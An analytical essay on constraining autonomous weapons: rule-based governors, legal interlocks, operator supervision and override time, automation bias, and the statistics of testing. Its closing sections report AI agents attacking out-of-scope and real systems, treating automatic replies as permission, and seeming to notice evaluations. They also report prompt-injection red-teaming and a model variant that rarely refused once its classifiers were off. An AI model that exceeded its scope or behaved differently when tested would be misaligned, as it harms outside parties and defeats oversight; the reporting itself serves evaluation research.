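Software that stops a munition from striking sites marked with a protective emblem can leave civilians worse off if commanders start to rely on it. An officer who would not otherwise have sent a munition into a town may do so because "it avoids hospitals", and most people in the town live in houses that carry no emblem. An enemy might also put the emblem on an ammunition store, which is illegal but would stop the software from attacking it. An army that repeatedly faced this tactic might switch the software off.

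### Advance control directives

Minimally just AI does not specify what a machine should do when it loses contact. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write this down beforehand in an "advance control directive". She models it on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would prepare the directive. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up an underwater patrol that lasts for weeks. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions and actions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover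 failures to act. In Devitt's example, an uncrewed vessel comes across a stranded ship and can help only by revealing its position.

Once out of contact with the commander, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the prescribed response, and give the commander a record when contact returns. Devitt regards rescue robots in collapsed mines, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic cyber defence as the less controversial uses. She argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive, but does not argue that armies should use them.

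By Devitt's account, nobody has tested such a directive, and the evidence from medicine is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, such as people with dementia and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but she reports extensive evidence that they have little connection to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and earlier conversations rarely cover what happens.

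Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that it cannot depart from what they authorised. Restricting the functions helps, but the machine's compliance helps less, because the main problem with directives in hospitals was that nobody had foreseen the situation. A doctor with an outdated directive can ask the family what the patient would have wanted, while a machine out of contact can only apply the closest scenario it has. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

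The analogy has another weakness, which she does not address. A patient signs a directive about her own body, but a commander would be signing one about other people's lives. The process may make the commander's decision better informed without giving those people any say in it.

A directive is only a document, so the machine still needs a mechanism to enforce it, such as a governor loaded with the directive's rules.

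### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A machine can keep following its rules after the officer who approved them has withdrawn the order. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) try to address this by attaching legal authority to each act. They designed their Autonomy Under Law Architecture for AI agents in general, including those of banks and government departments, and discuss defence in part of the paper.

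An armed force would first register each system and record who is responsible for it. It would then load the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan as "smart legal instruments". These documents keep their ordinary wording, but planners pair some paragraphs with a rule in code that specifies a condition, what the system may or may not do, and any notice it must give.

A component called the legal interlock checks each act before it happens. It first confirms that the system is still the one on the register, so that a retrained model does not inherit permission given to an earlier version. It then returns one of four verdicts:

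- Allow: the act goes ahead.
- Deny: the interlock blocks it.
- Escalate: a named person must decide.
- Forward: the interlock passes the case to a central system, the control plane, which holds the current state of each authorisation.

The interlock also records the verdict, the time and the version of the rule it applied. Plans for chosen kinds of attack can require separate approval through the interlocks of a commander and a legal officer, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force alone.

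When a machine operates out of contact, a dedicated chip inside it would apply the rules. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Before launch, the drone receives four rules, and the chip refuses any manoeuvre that breaks one. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records, and the control plane checks them against two further rules. If a commander cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation cannot take effect until the link returns. However, the drone's authority expires automatically at limits set in the plan, such as the end of a fixed period. A verdict of "escalate" is of little use while the link is down, so planners would need to set a default, such as holding fire.

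The architecture is so far only a design. A supercomputing centre was running simulations to compare the harm AI agents cause with and without it, but Blycha and colleagues had no results to report. They call their statements that it prevents certain failures "design claims" that still need a formal specification and a threat model. They leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

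The architecture would probably be most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators need to know who approved an attack and under which version of the rules. It does less to prevent a bad attack that someone has properly approved.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Prohibitions, obligations, a necessity score and a description of the scene | Attack blocked, or permitted with a chosen weapon and release point | Simulated scenarios with invented weapon data |
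| Minimally just AI | Protected symbols, sites and signs of surrender | An abort, or nothing | An argument and a call for tests |
| Advance control directive | Scenarios, permitted actions and the commander's attitude to risk | A prescribed response and a record | No trial, and poor results for the medical model |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Registered system, orders and rules in code | Allow, deny, escalate or forward, and a record | A fictional example, with simulations unfinished |

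### Sound rules, wrong scene

All four depend on a description of the scene, and a correct rule gives a wrong result if the description is wrong. If the map in the simulated aircraft had not shown the cemetery, the governor would have evaluated "target close to a cultural landmark" as false, not applied the prohibition, and allowed an attack on a funeral without any error in its logic.

Engineers can reduce this danger by changing what the software does when information is missing. The software could require positive evidence that no landmark is near before allowing an attack, rather than blocking an attack only when it detects a landmark. A gap in the map would then stop the attack. This rule would also prevent many lawful attacks in poorly mapped areas, and it would still fail if the map wrongly marked a crowded building as empty.

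As another safeguard, the robot in Arkin's design attaches a level of certainty to each identification, and the governor ignores those below a threshold that people set before the mission. This helps when the software assigns low certainty, but software can also be wrong with high confidence. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when there are only cardboard cut-outs of wheels, placed to fool it. That figure measures how well the image fits what the model learned in training, and an enemy can make a decoy that fits.

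Even correct accuracy figures can mislead, because the share of flagged trucks that are civilian also depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose a recogniser correctly flags 95 percent of enemy trucks and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. On a road with one enemy truck for every nineteen civilian trucks, it flags on average 0.95 enemy trucks and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 civilian trucks out of every twenty. Half the trucks that a rule treats as enemy are therefore civilian. At a front line where nearly every truck belongs to the enemy, a weapon using the same recogniser and rule would rarely attack a civilian truck.

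Combining sources helps if their errors are independent. If a camera misses 10 percent of hospitals and a map omits 5 percent, only 0.5 percent will be missed by both. But both are likely to miss a clinic that moved into an unmarked school last week, and Devitt warns that a creative enemy may plant false evidence in several kinds of data at once. Blycha and colleagues propose that the interlock reject data whose origin it cannot verify. That protects against forged reports, but not against physical decoys, such as cardboard wheels, recorded by an authentic camera.

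### Limits outside the model and limits inside it

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. People can limit such a model by putting a barrier between it and the world, or by training or instructing it to limit its own actions.

Suppose the owners of the program that protects the hospital's network want it never to disconnect computers on the intensive care ward. They could write "never disconnect intensive care computers" in its instructions, or they could withhold the passwords and permissions it would need to disconnect them. If they withhold these, its command to disconnect will fail even if the model misreads its instructions or an attacker persuades it that the ward is an exception.

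A separate circuit can enforce a geographic cut-off on a weapon by reading the weapon's position and controlling the trigger. If the model proposes an attack outside the permitted area, the circuit blocks it. The circuit still needs an accurate position, which jamming can prevent it from getting. Instructing the model to stay inside the area only makes a breach less likely, and people have to run tests to measure by how much.

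There is some evidence that outside controls make different models behave more alike. Blycha and colleagues describe two Australian studies of "harnesses", layers of fixed software around language models that advise on public services. In one study of ten models from five suppliers, the rates at which models refused requests differed by up to 95.9 percentage points without a harness and up to 21.9 with one. A small model with the harness was more accurate about when to refuse than any of the leading models without it.

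The other study scored about 12,600 answers from four leading models, and its harness improved the results of all four. But the harness also included written instructions for the model. Its two main fixed checks, on sources and citations, accounted for 39 to 97 percent of the improvement, so in some cases much of the effect came from elsewhere. The researchers limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded systems that act by themselves, so the studies provide little evidence about weapons.

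A control outside the model can introduce its own weaknesses. One harness treated every document in its registry as trustworthy, which made its model easier to mislead with instructions hidden in those documents than a model that looked up sources without a harness. An additional integrity check and a change to the required answer format fixed the affected cases. An outside control also works only if the model has no way around it. If a drone's planning software can rewrite the file that contains the boundary, the model still controls the boundary.

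The main difficulty is that a simple barrier can check only simple conditions. A circuit can compare coordinates, read a clock or count shots, but it cannot recognise a surrendering soldier. Recognising surrender requires a camera and another learned model, which can also make mistakes. The ethical governor has this problem because, although its rules are outside the component that proposes the attack, it relies on perception software to determine whether they apply.

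The architecture of Blycha and colleagues has a sensible rule for such cases. A learned component may turn "allow" into "deny" or refer a decision to a person, but it can never turn "deny" into "allow". In a weapon, a recogniser that detects raised hands can stop an attack inside the permitted square, but no recogniser, however confident, can authorise one outside it. A recogniser's mistakes can therefore make the army miss a target or fail to stop an attack that the fixed limits allow, but they cannot widen those limits.

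The model still needs good training even with an interlock. Blycha and colleagues treat the two as complementary, because an agent that already tries to follow the law attempts fewer acts that the interlock must deny. Training may also be the only protection where no fixed limit applies. For example, an interlock that only restricts attacks to a given square before three o'clock will allow an attack there on either a tank or a man with his hands up, and only the model can tell them apart.

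## Human supervision after activation

A person watching a weapon could tell a tank from a man with his hands up and stop the attack. Whether she can save him depends on how much time she has, what she can see, whether she understands what the weapon is about to do, and whether she has the authority to stop it. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) writes that a supervisor on the loop may have only a time-restricted veto. Such a supervisor can make a system look controlled without affecting what it does.

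### What an override needs

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, sets out three conditions for real control at the moment of use. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's judgement instead of trusting it too much. Bode and Watts add that operators need a way to abort.

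A supervisor needs time, a clear picture of the situation, a working way to intervene, knowledge of the system's weaknesses and the authority to act. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. A supervisor with a minute to decide, a clear picture and a working abort button will still let a mistaken attack go ahead if nobody has told her that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks. If she knows this but needs permission from a colonel who isn't answering, she still can't stop the attack.

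All of this takes time, and for an incoming missile one can estimate how much there is. Suppose a radar detects the missile at distance D, the missile flies at speed v, and the defenders must hit it before it gets closer than d. The defensive system needs m seconds to go from identifying the missile to launching an interceptor, which then flies for f seconds. What remains is for the person:

Time for the supervisor = (D − d)/v − m − f

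Bode and Watts cite a report that the Tor-M1, a Russian short-range air defence system, can take as little as eight seconds from identification to launch, so m is 8 seconds in this example. The other values, 1.5 kilometres for d and 3 seconds for f, are invented.

| Incoming object | Speed | Detected at | Time until the defenders must hit it | Time for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 50 m/s | 12 km | 210 s | 199 s |
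| Slow missile | 300 m/s | 12 km | 35 s | 24 s |
| Slow missile, hidden by hills at first | 300 m/s | 6 km | 15 s | 4 s |
| Fast missile | 900 m/s | 12 km | 11.7 s | 0.7 s |

If the supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice the alarm, 10 to compare the object with flight plans and other radars, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button, she needs 16 seconds per object. She has time to make a proper decision about the drone, and barely enough for one slow missile that the radar detects early. If two such missiles arrive together, she has only 12 seconds for each.

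In the last two rows of the table, the operator has too little time to use her override, so the outcome depends on what the system does when she doesn't respond. If it needs her approval to fire, the missile gets through while she is still reading the screen. If it fires unless she objects, it will also fire at a friendly aircraft that it has mistaken for a missile.

The table assumes that the system waits for her as long as it safely can. A system that fires as soon as it is ready gives her only eight seconds before launch, even against a drone that is more than three minutes away. Designers could make it hold fire until the last safe moment, but the defenders would then have no time for a second shot if the first missed.

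### The Patriot shootings

In semi-automatic mode, the American air defence system Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) says that engineers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify.

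Early guidance therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode. The army changed this practice in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scuds were ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in each step, so crews needed the automatic mode against them. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the army complacent. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The jet did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, so the crew fired. Afterward, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode.

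About a week later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the units should prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire. An interceptor launched, flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched with its own seeker, and found a US Navy F-18.

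The two shootings killed three airmen and accounted for two of the eleven engagements that Patriot units fought in the campaign. Between the two, Bode and Watts recount, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him and attacked what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews in both cases did what the army had trained them to do. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the order to bring launchers to ready supports his reading. The director had the authority and the means to stop the attack, but he either didn't know or didn't remember what his own order would do.

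As a remedy, the US Air Force took over authority for Patriot shots and required its controllers to approve each one. This gave the decision to people with a better view of the air traffic, but it created a new problem because a ballistic missile often arrives before they can answer. Hawley writes that the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

He is also scathing about the official requirement for "positive human control" over such systems, a term nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

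### A person in charge and 176 dead

Bode and Watts catalogue 28 air defence systems from around the world and examine four sets of failures in detail, including the Patriot cases. They argue that as machines have taken over more tasks, operators have moved from actively controlling a system to passively supervising it, and that the few tasks left to them are impossibly complex at the critical moment.

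In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile launcher shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. By the Iranian account, the operator tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. This kind of launcher typically works without a link to the national radar network. The aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor could all have identified it as an airliner.

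Bode and Watts could not establish whether the Tor-M1 was in automatic or manual mode. They think manual is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused the two. If so, a person made the very bad decision to fire, and being in the loop had not given him the information or time he needed.

The four cases are all failures, so they can't show how often supervision works. Newspapers may never report an operator who correctly cancels an attack on an airliner. Bode and Watts also make the broader claim that decades of using these systems have quietly lowered the standard of control that states regard as acceptable. That is plausible, but it rests on interpreting what armed forces do, since few of them state such a standard openly.

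### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on its bad advice, or fail to act because it gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds there was no recommendation.

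People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people who knew a little more and 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident.

Changing an answer could still be reasonable, because the advice was often right and participants had little success on their own. They averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to what they would have scored by guessing.

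Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets training as officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured how often people followed wrong AI advice only in the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, against 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

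The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. This number looks too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, which comes to about 519 trials, and the count for cadets is 516. The count therefore seems to include many cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The same problem would probably make the public's rate of following bad advice look too low, since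 they were worse at the task and would more often have started out agreeing with a wrong adviser. So this problem doesn't account for the cadets' advantage.

It is less clear that training produced the cadets' advantage over the public. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets knew more about AI to begin with. The cadets were also volunteers taking a 12-minute survey, under no real threat. Bode points to research showing that people defer to machines more under stress, which suggests that these error rates could be higher in combat. Neither experiment measured failures to act when a system gives no warning, or how people perform when monitoring a screen all night.

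### Why better automation makes it harder to take over

Air defence crews spend much of their time watching a screen, often all night. In 2004 the general in charge of the army's air defence school asked how to keep them vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay vigilant reliably under those conditions, however good the training.

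A more reliable machine is harder to supervise, because the supervisor has less reason to check it and fewer chances to practise. A 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes how people who are out of the loop lose their skills and their awareness of what is happening. This leaves them poorly prepared to step in when the machine fails.

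A more accurate system can be safer even if its supervisor grows bored and catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 alarms and an alert supervisor catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A much better system makes one mistake in 1,000 alarms, and its bored supervisor has a one in ten chance of catching it, so on average 0.9 mistakes get through. The second arrangement is far safer, but almost all of the safety comes from the machine, so an army would be wrong to describe the bored supervisor as its safeguard.

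Training can help somewhat. The army now includes incidents like those of 2003 in its Patriot courses and teaches crews to question the system's classifications, although Hawley thinks the courses are still too short.

### Variable autonomy

If constant supervision doesn't work, one could ask for a person's attention only when it is most useful. Methnani, Dignum and colleagues propose variable autonomy, in which a system's level of independence can change during use, from full autonomy to complete remote control. A person can also take over some functions and leave others to the machine.

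Designers have to decide which aspects of the system's autonomy may vary, such as the actions it may take without asking, its tasks, or the information it can use. They also have to decide who may change the level of autonomy (the person, the machine or both), what triggers a change, and whether it happens before something goes wrong or only afterwards. Methnani and colleagues argue that making these decisions beforehand forces an organisation to say who is responsible for what.

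For an air defence battery, the rule might require approval for every shot whenever an airliner is due within 50 kilometres. When no airliner is due, the system could fire by itself, but only at objects on a ballistic path. Such a rule would suit Patriot, whose automatic mode Hawley criticises as mostly all or nothing.

But a system with several levels of autonomy gives its operators another thing to get wrong. When commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby and left the rest of the system in automatic mode, they improvised a kind of variable autonomy. The system shot down the F-18 because the tactical director lost track of which level it was at.

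Sudden handovers are also dangerous. Methnani and colleagues warn that designers must not assume a person can take control at once without disruption, or even that anyone will respond. Suppose the battery software's assessment of an object becomes uncertain with four seconds left, and it passes the decision to a supervisor who needs sixteen. She is then responsible for a decision she has no time to make. The software should pass her the decision only while she still has enough time, and it needs a default for when she does not respond.

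A good default for when the operator does not respond is easier to find for some weapons than for others. A loitering munition can usually break off without doing harm, but a ship that holds its fire may sink. For the ship, it is better to change the level of autonomy ahead of time, for example ten minutes before an airliner comes into range, than to hand over control during an attack.

There is little evidence for variable autonomy in weapons. Methnani and colleagues mention studies in which robots performed better when a person could step in, but their worked example is a dispute over Apple Card credit limits. That example involves less time pressure than many uses of weapons, since a customer who appeals a credit decision can wait a day for a person to review it.

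### Certifying the system instead

The engineer Mary Cummings argues that certifying a system beforehand can protect civilians better than adding a hurried operator. Testers can take months over a question that an operator has to answer in seconds. They can run the same scenario thousands of times and correct the errors they find, and they aren't frightened or tired. If the certified system makes fewer mistakes alone than with an operator, more people will die if an operator is required.

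An article in War on the Rocks argues that a system with a human in the loop sometimes performs worse than one without, and gives ship self-defence as an example. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode that identification with their own mistaken judgement.

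The main reply is that certifiers cannot foresee the particular attack. No tester of the Tor-M1, for example, could have known that Flight 752 would take off a few hours after a missile attack. A certificate covers a type of weapon in certain conditions, so it does not meet the demand for control over individual attacks, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Bode and Watts likewise consider human-machine interaction the decisive part of control, partly because it happens while the weapon is in use.

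Cummings's side can answer that a certificate may come with conditions, such as keeping the system switched off near an open airport. Someone then has to check that the conditions hold, but may have hours to do so. In Iran, if officials had closed the airspace that night, they would have done more for the passengers than a better-trained operator with ten seconds to decide.

That answer is persuasive for defence against fast missiles, where the operator has almost no time and officials can often clear the sky in advance. It is much weaker for a munition that searches the countryside for two hours. Nobody can close the countryside to people who are fleeing or want to surrender. The munition's supervisor could also have several minutes to look at each target, so the case against relying on a hurried operator does not justify removing the supervisor here.

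## Testing whether a system stays within its limits

Cummings's proposal to certify weapons depends on finding out, before anyone uses a weapon, how often it will break its limits. Lawyers review whether its use would be legal, and engineers test how it behaves. Both are needed, because the lawyers' conclusion often depends on the test results.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the ICRC's commentary, this means the weapon's normal or expected use, so reviewers need not consider every possible misuse. For example, a rifle passes review even though someone could fire it at civilians. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

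Reviewers can assess a rifle mostly from its design and ammunition. For a munition that searches for tanks, they also need to know how often it mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, and in what surroundings this happens. Sensible reviewers might therefore approve it only on conditions such as open ground, a two-hour limit and no farm machinery nearby. The commander must still check that those conditions hold and judge each attack.

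The main weakness of weapons reviews is that each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. States can argue that publishing a weapon's flaws would help an enemy exploit them. That is a fair reason for keeping test data secret, but not for withholding whether a review took place or how it worked.

### Verification and validation

Engineers usually call this work "testing, evaluation, verification and validation". Testing means running the system and recording what it does, and evaluation means judging those records against a standard. Verification means checking whether the system matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use.

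A munition that always stays 300 metres from listed buildings could pass verification but fail validation in a town where families are living in unlisted barns.

Engineers can sometimes verify a simple limit completely. A cut-off circuit that receives a position and a time has so little logic that they can prove it never permits an attack when the reported position is outside square D-14. They cannot do this for "attack only tanks", because nobody can write down exactly which camera images show a tank. They have to test the system on a sample of scenes and estimate its failure rate.

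The choice of scenes strongly affects what testers learn. If every trial includes a real tank, they learn which object the munition selects, but not what it does during two hours over countryside where the only vehicles are tractors.

### What 300 clean trials show

Let p be the unknown chance that the munition breaks a limit in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

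(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a munition completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with about 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/300, or 1 percent, but they cannot claim a lower rate at that confidence. A munition that fails 1 percent of the time would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

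The 95 percent describes the method, which gives a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1 percent. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before the tests.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Expected failures in 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
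| Below 10% | 29 | 100 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 10 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.1 |

Few armies could afford to fly thousands of munitions on a range, so the lower rows require simulation. A computer can run 30,000 trials quickly, but those trials use simulated tanks and mud, which may differ from real ones.

Failures raise the upper bound on the failure rate, to about 1.6 percent for one failure in 300 trials and about 2.1 percent for two. If engineers fix the fault after a failure, they can't discard that trial and keep the other 299, because those tested the unrepaired version. Rerunning the same 300 scenes isn't enough either, because the repair may work only on those scenes.

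### Trials that are too alike

Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenes, each repeated ten times. If the munition always responds to a given scene in the same way, the repeats add no information. The testers effectively have 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

In less extreme cases, a rough rule for the effective number of trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scene, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different scenes) to 1 (identical). With ten runs per scene and ρ = 0.5, 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the bound is about 5.5 percent.

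War makes this worse, because many copies of the same software may meet the same unfamiliar object on the same day.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition fails in 0.1 percent of ordinary scenes and 30 percent of scenes with a certain kind of decoy. The testers gave that decoy little thought, so it appears in only one trial in a thousand. The overall failure rate in testing is then about 0.13 percent, and the munition has roughly a two in three chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

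If the enemy discovers the decoy and puts it in half the places where the munition will search, the failure rate rises to about 15 percent, although the munition has not changed. Bad weather can also make test results misleading, but an enemy deliberately looks for the conditions in which a weapon performs worst.

Testers can use a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. The security company Gray Swan did this for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model made by OpenAI, by hiding malicious instructions in material the model had to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent when attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 percent. A test that allowed one attempt per scenario would have made the model look much safer than it is against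 a persistent attacker.

A red team can prove that a weapon has a weakness, but it may miss others that a more inventive enemy would find, with months to work on the problem and captured munitions to examine. Testing is still worth doing because it can expose a bad weapon and show in which conditions a better one works. The army should state those conditions alongside the 1 percent figure and stop relying on the figure when they change.

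### When engineers retrain the system

Engineers who change a line of hand-written code can often trace which functions depend on it, but the effects of retraining a neural network are harder to trace. If they train a recogniser on pictures of tanks in snow, they adjust numbers that it also uses to recognise bulldozers, so its errors may change in cases they did not intend to affect. The 300 clean trials tested the previous version, so they set no strict bound for the new one.

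Software developers use regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Directive 3000.09 calls for it when developers modify an autonomous weapon. Testers also need scenes that the developers have never seen, because developers gradually tune a system to the scenes used for every update.

Testing only the complete product can miss the loss of a safeguard between versions. The research organisation SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's models would refuse requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch biological misuse. OpenAI normally runs its models with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous activity. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused when the classifiers were off, unlike GPT-6 Astra before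 it. The variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed the change. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request.

Article 36 does not define "new weapon", so it is unclear whether a retrained munition needs another legal review. A reasonable test would be whether the change could affect what the munition attacks. Retraining its target recogniser almost always could. An army that updates its drones every week can't repeat a months-long review each time, so its lawyers would probably have to approve the update procedure instead, including which test results would block an update.

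### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Some of the best recent evidence on whether machines obey limits comes from AI agents, language models that use computers to carry out long tasks. In cyber exercises, testers give an agent a simulated network to break into and a scope, which is the set of systems it may attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts an agent as cheating if it pursues its goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had tested for cheating sometimes attempted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so at a rate of 12.6 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed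 some cases. Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with capability, and AISI suspects that training details matter more.

The agents' own accounts were unreliable. When AISI asked them about their cheating, they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. An army testing an agent would therefore need independent records of what it did.

A week after that report, agents in another AISI exercise acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that were in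 scope and named several systems that were not, but AISI intended the agents to attack nothing outside the simulated networks. The instructions left the agents to infer that real systems on neither list were also off limits.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested how much the wording of its instructions affected whether it stayed within its limits. In the simulated exercises, which contained no real targets, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The true rate under the clearer instructions could still be about 1.3 percent.

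On 28 September AISI published a higher figure, with Astra completing an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, were off. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automatic. A system that asks before acting is safe only if it treats anything less than clear approval as a refusal.

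OpenAI's own test ranked the two newer models in the opposite order from AISI's. OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and planted two services nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's test, Astra broke its limits more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to break their limits, and learning to avoid one kind of violation does not guarantee avoiding another. OpenAI warns that Astra's result does not show that it would respect every boundary in the real world.

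### Machines that may recognise a test

A low failure rate is also weaker evidence if the system can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task. In 20,000 control runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate below 0.015 percent. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. More trials of the same kind would lower the calculated bound but would not resolve the doubt about whether Astra behaves differently when it detects a test.

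Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacked forbidden targets only when it correctly judged them to be fake, AISI's 29.2 percent would be a poor guide to its behaviour on a real network. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its results. This possibility offers only limited reassurance, because models from another company had earlier described real parts of their surroundings as simulated and then gone out of scope.

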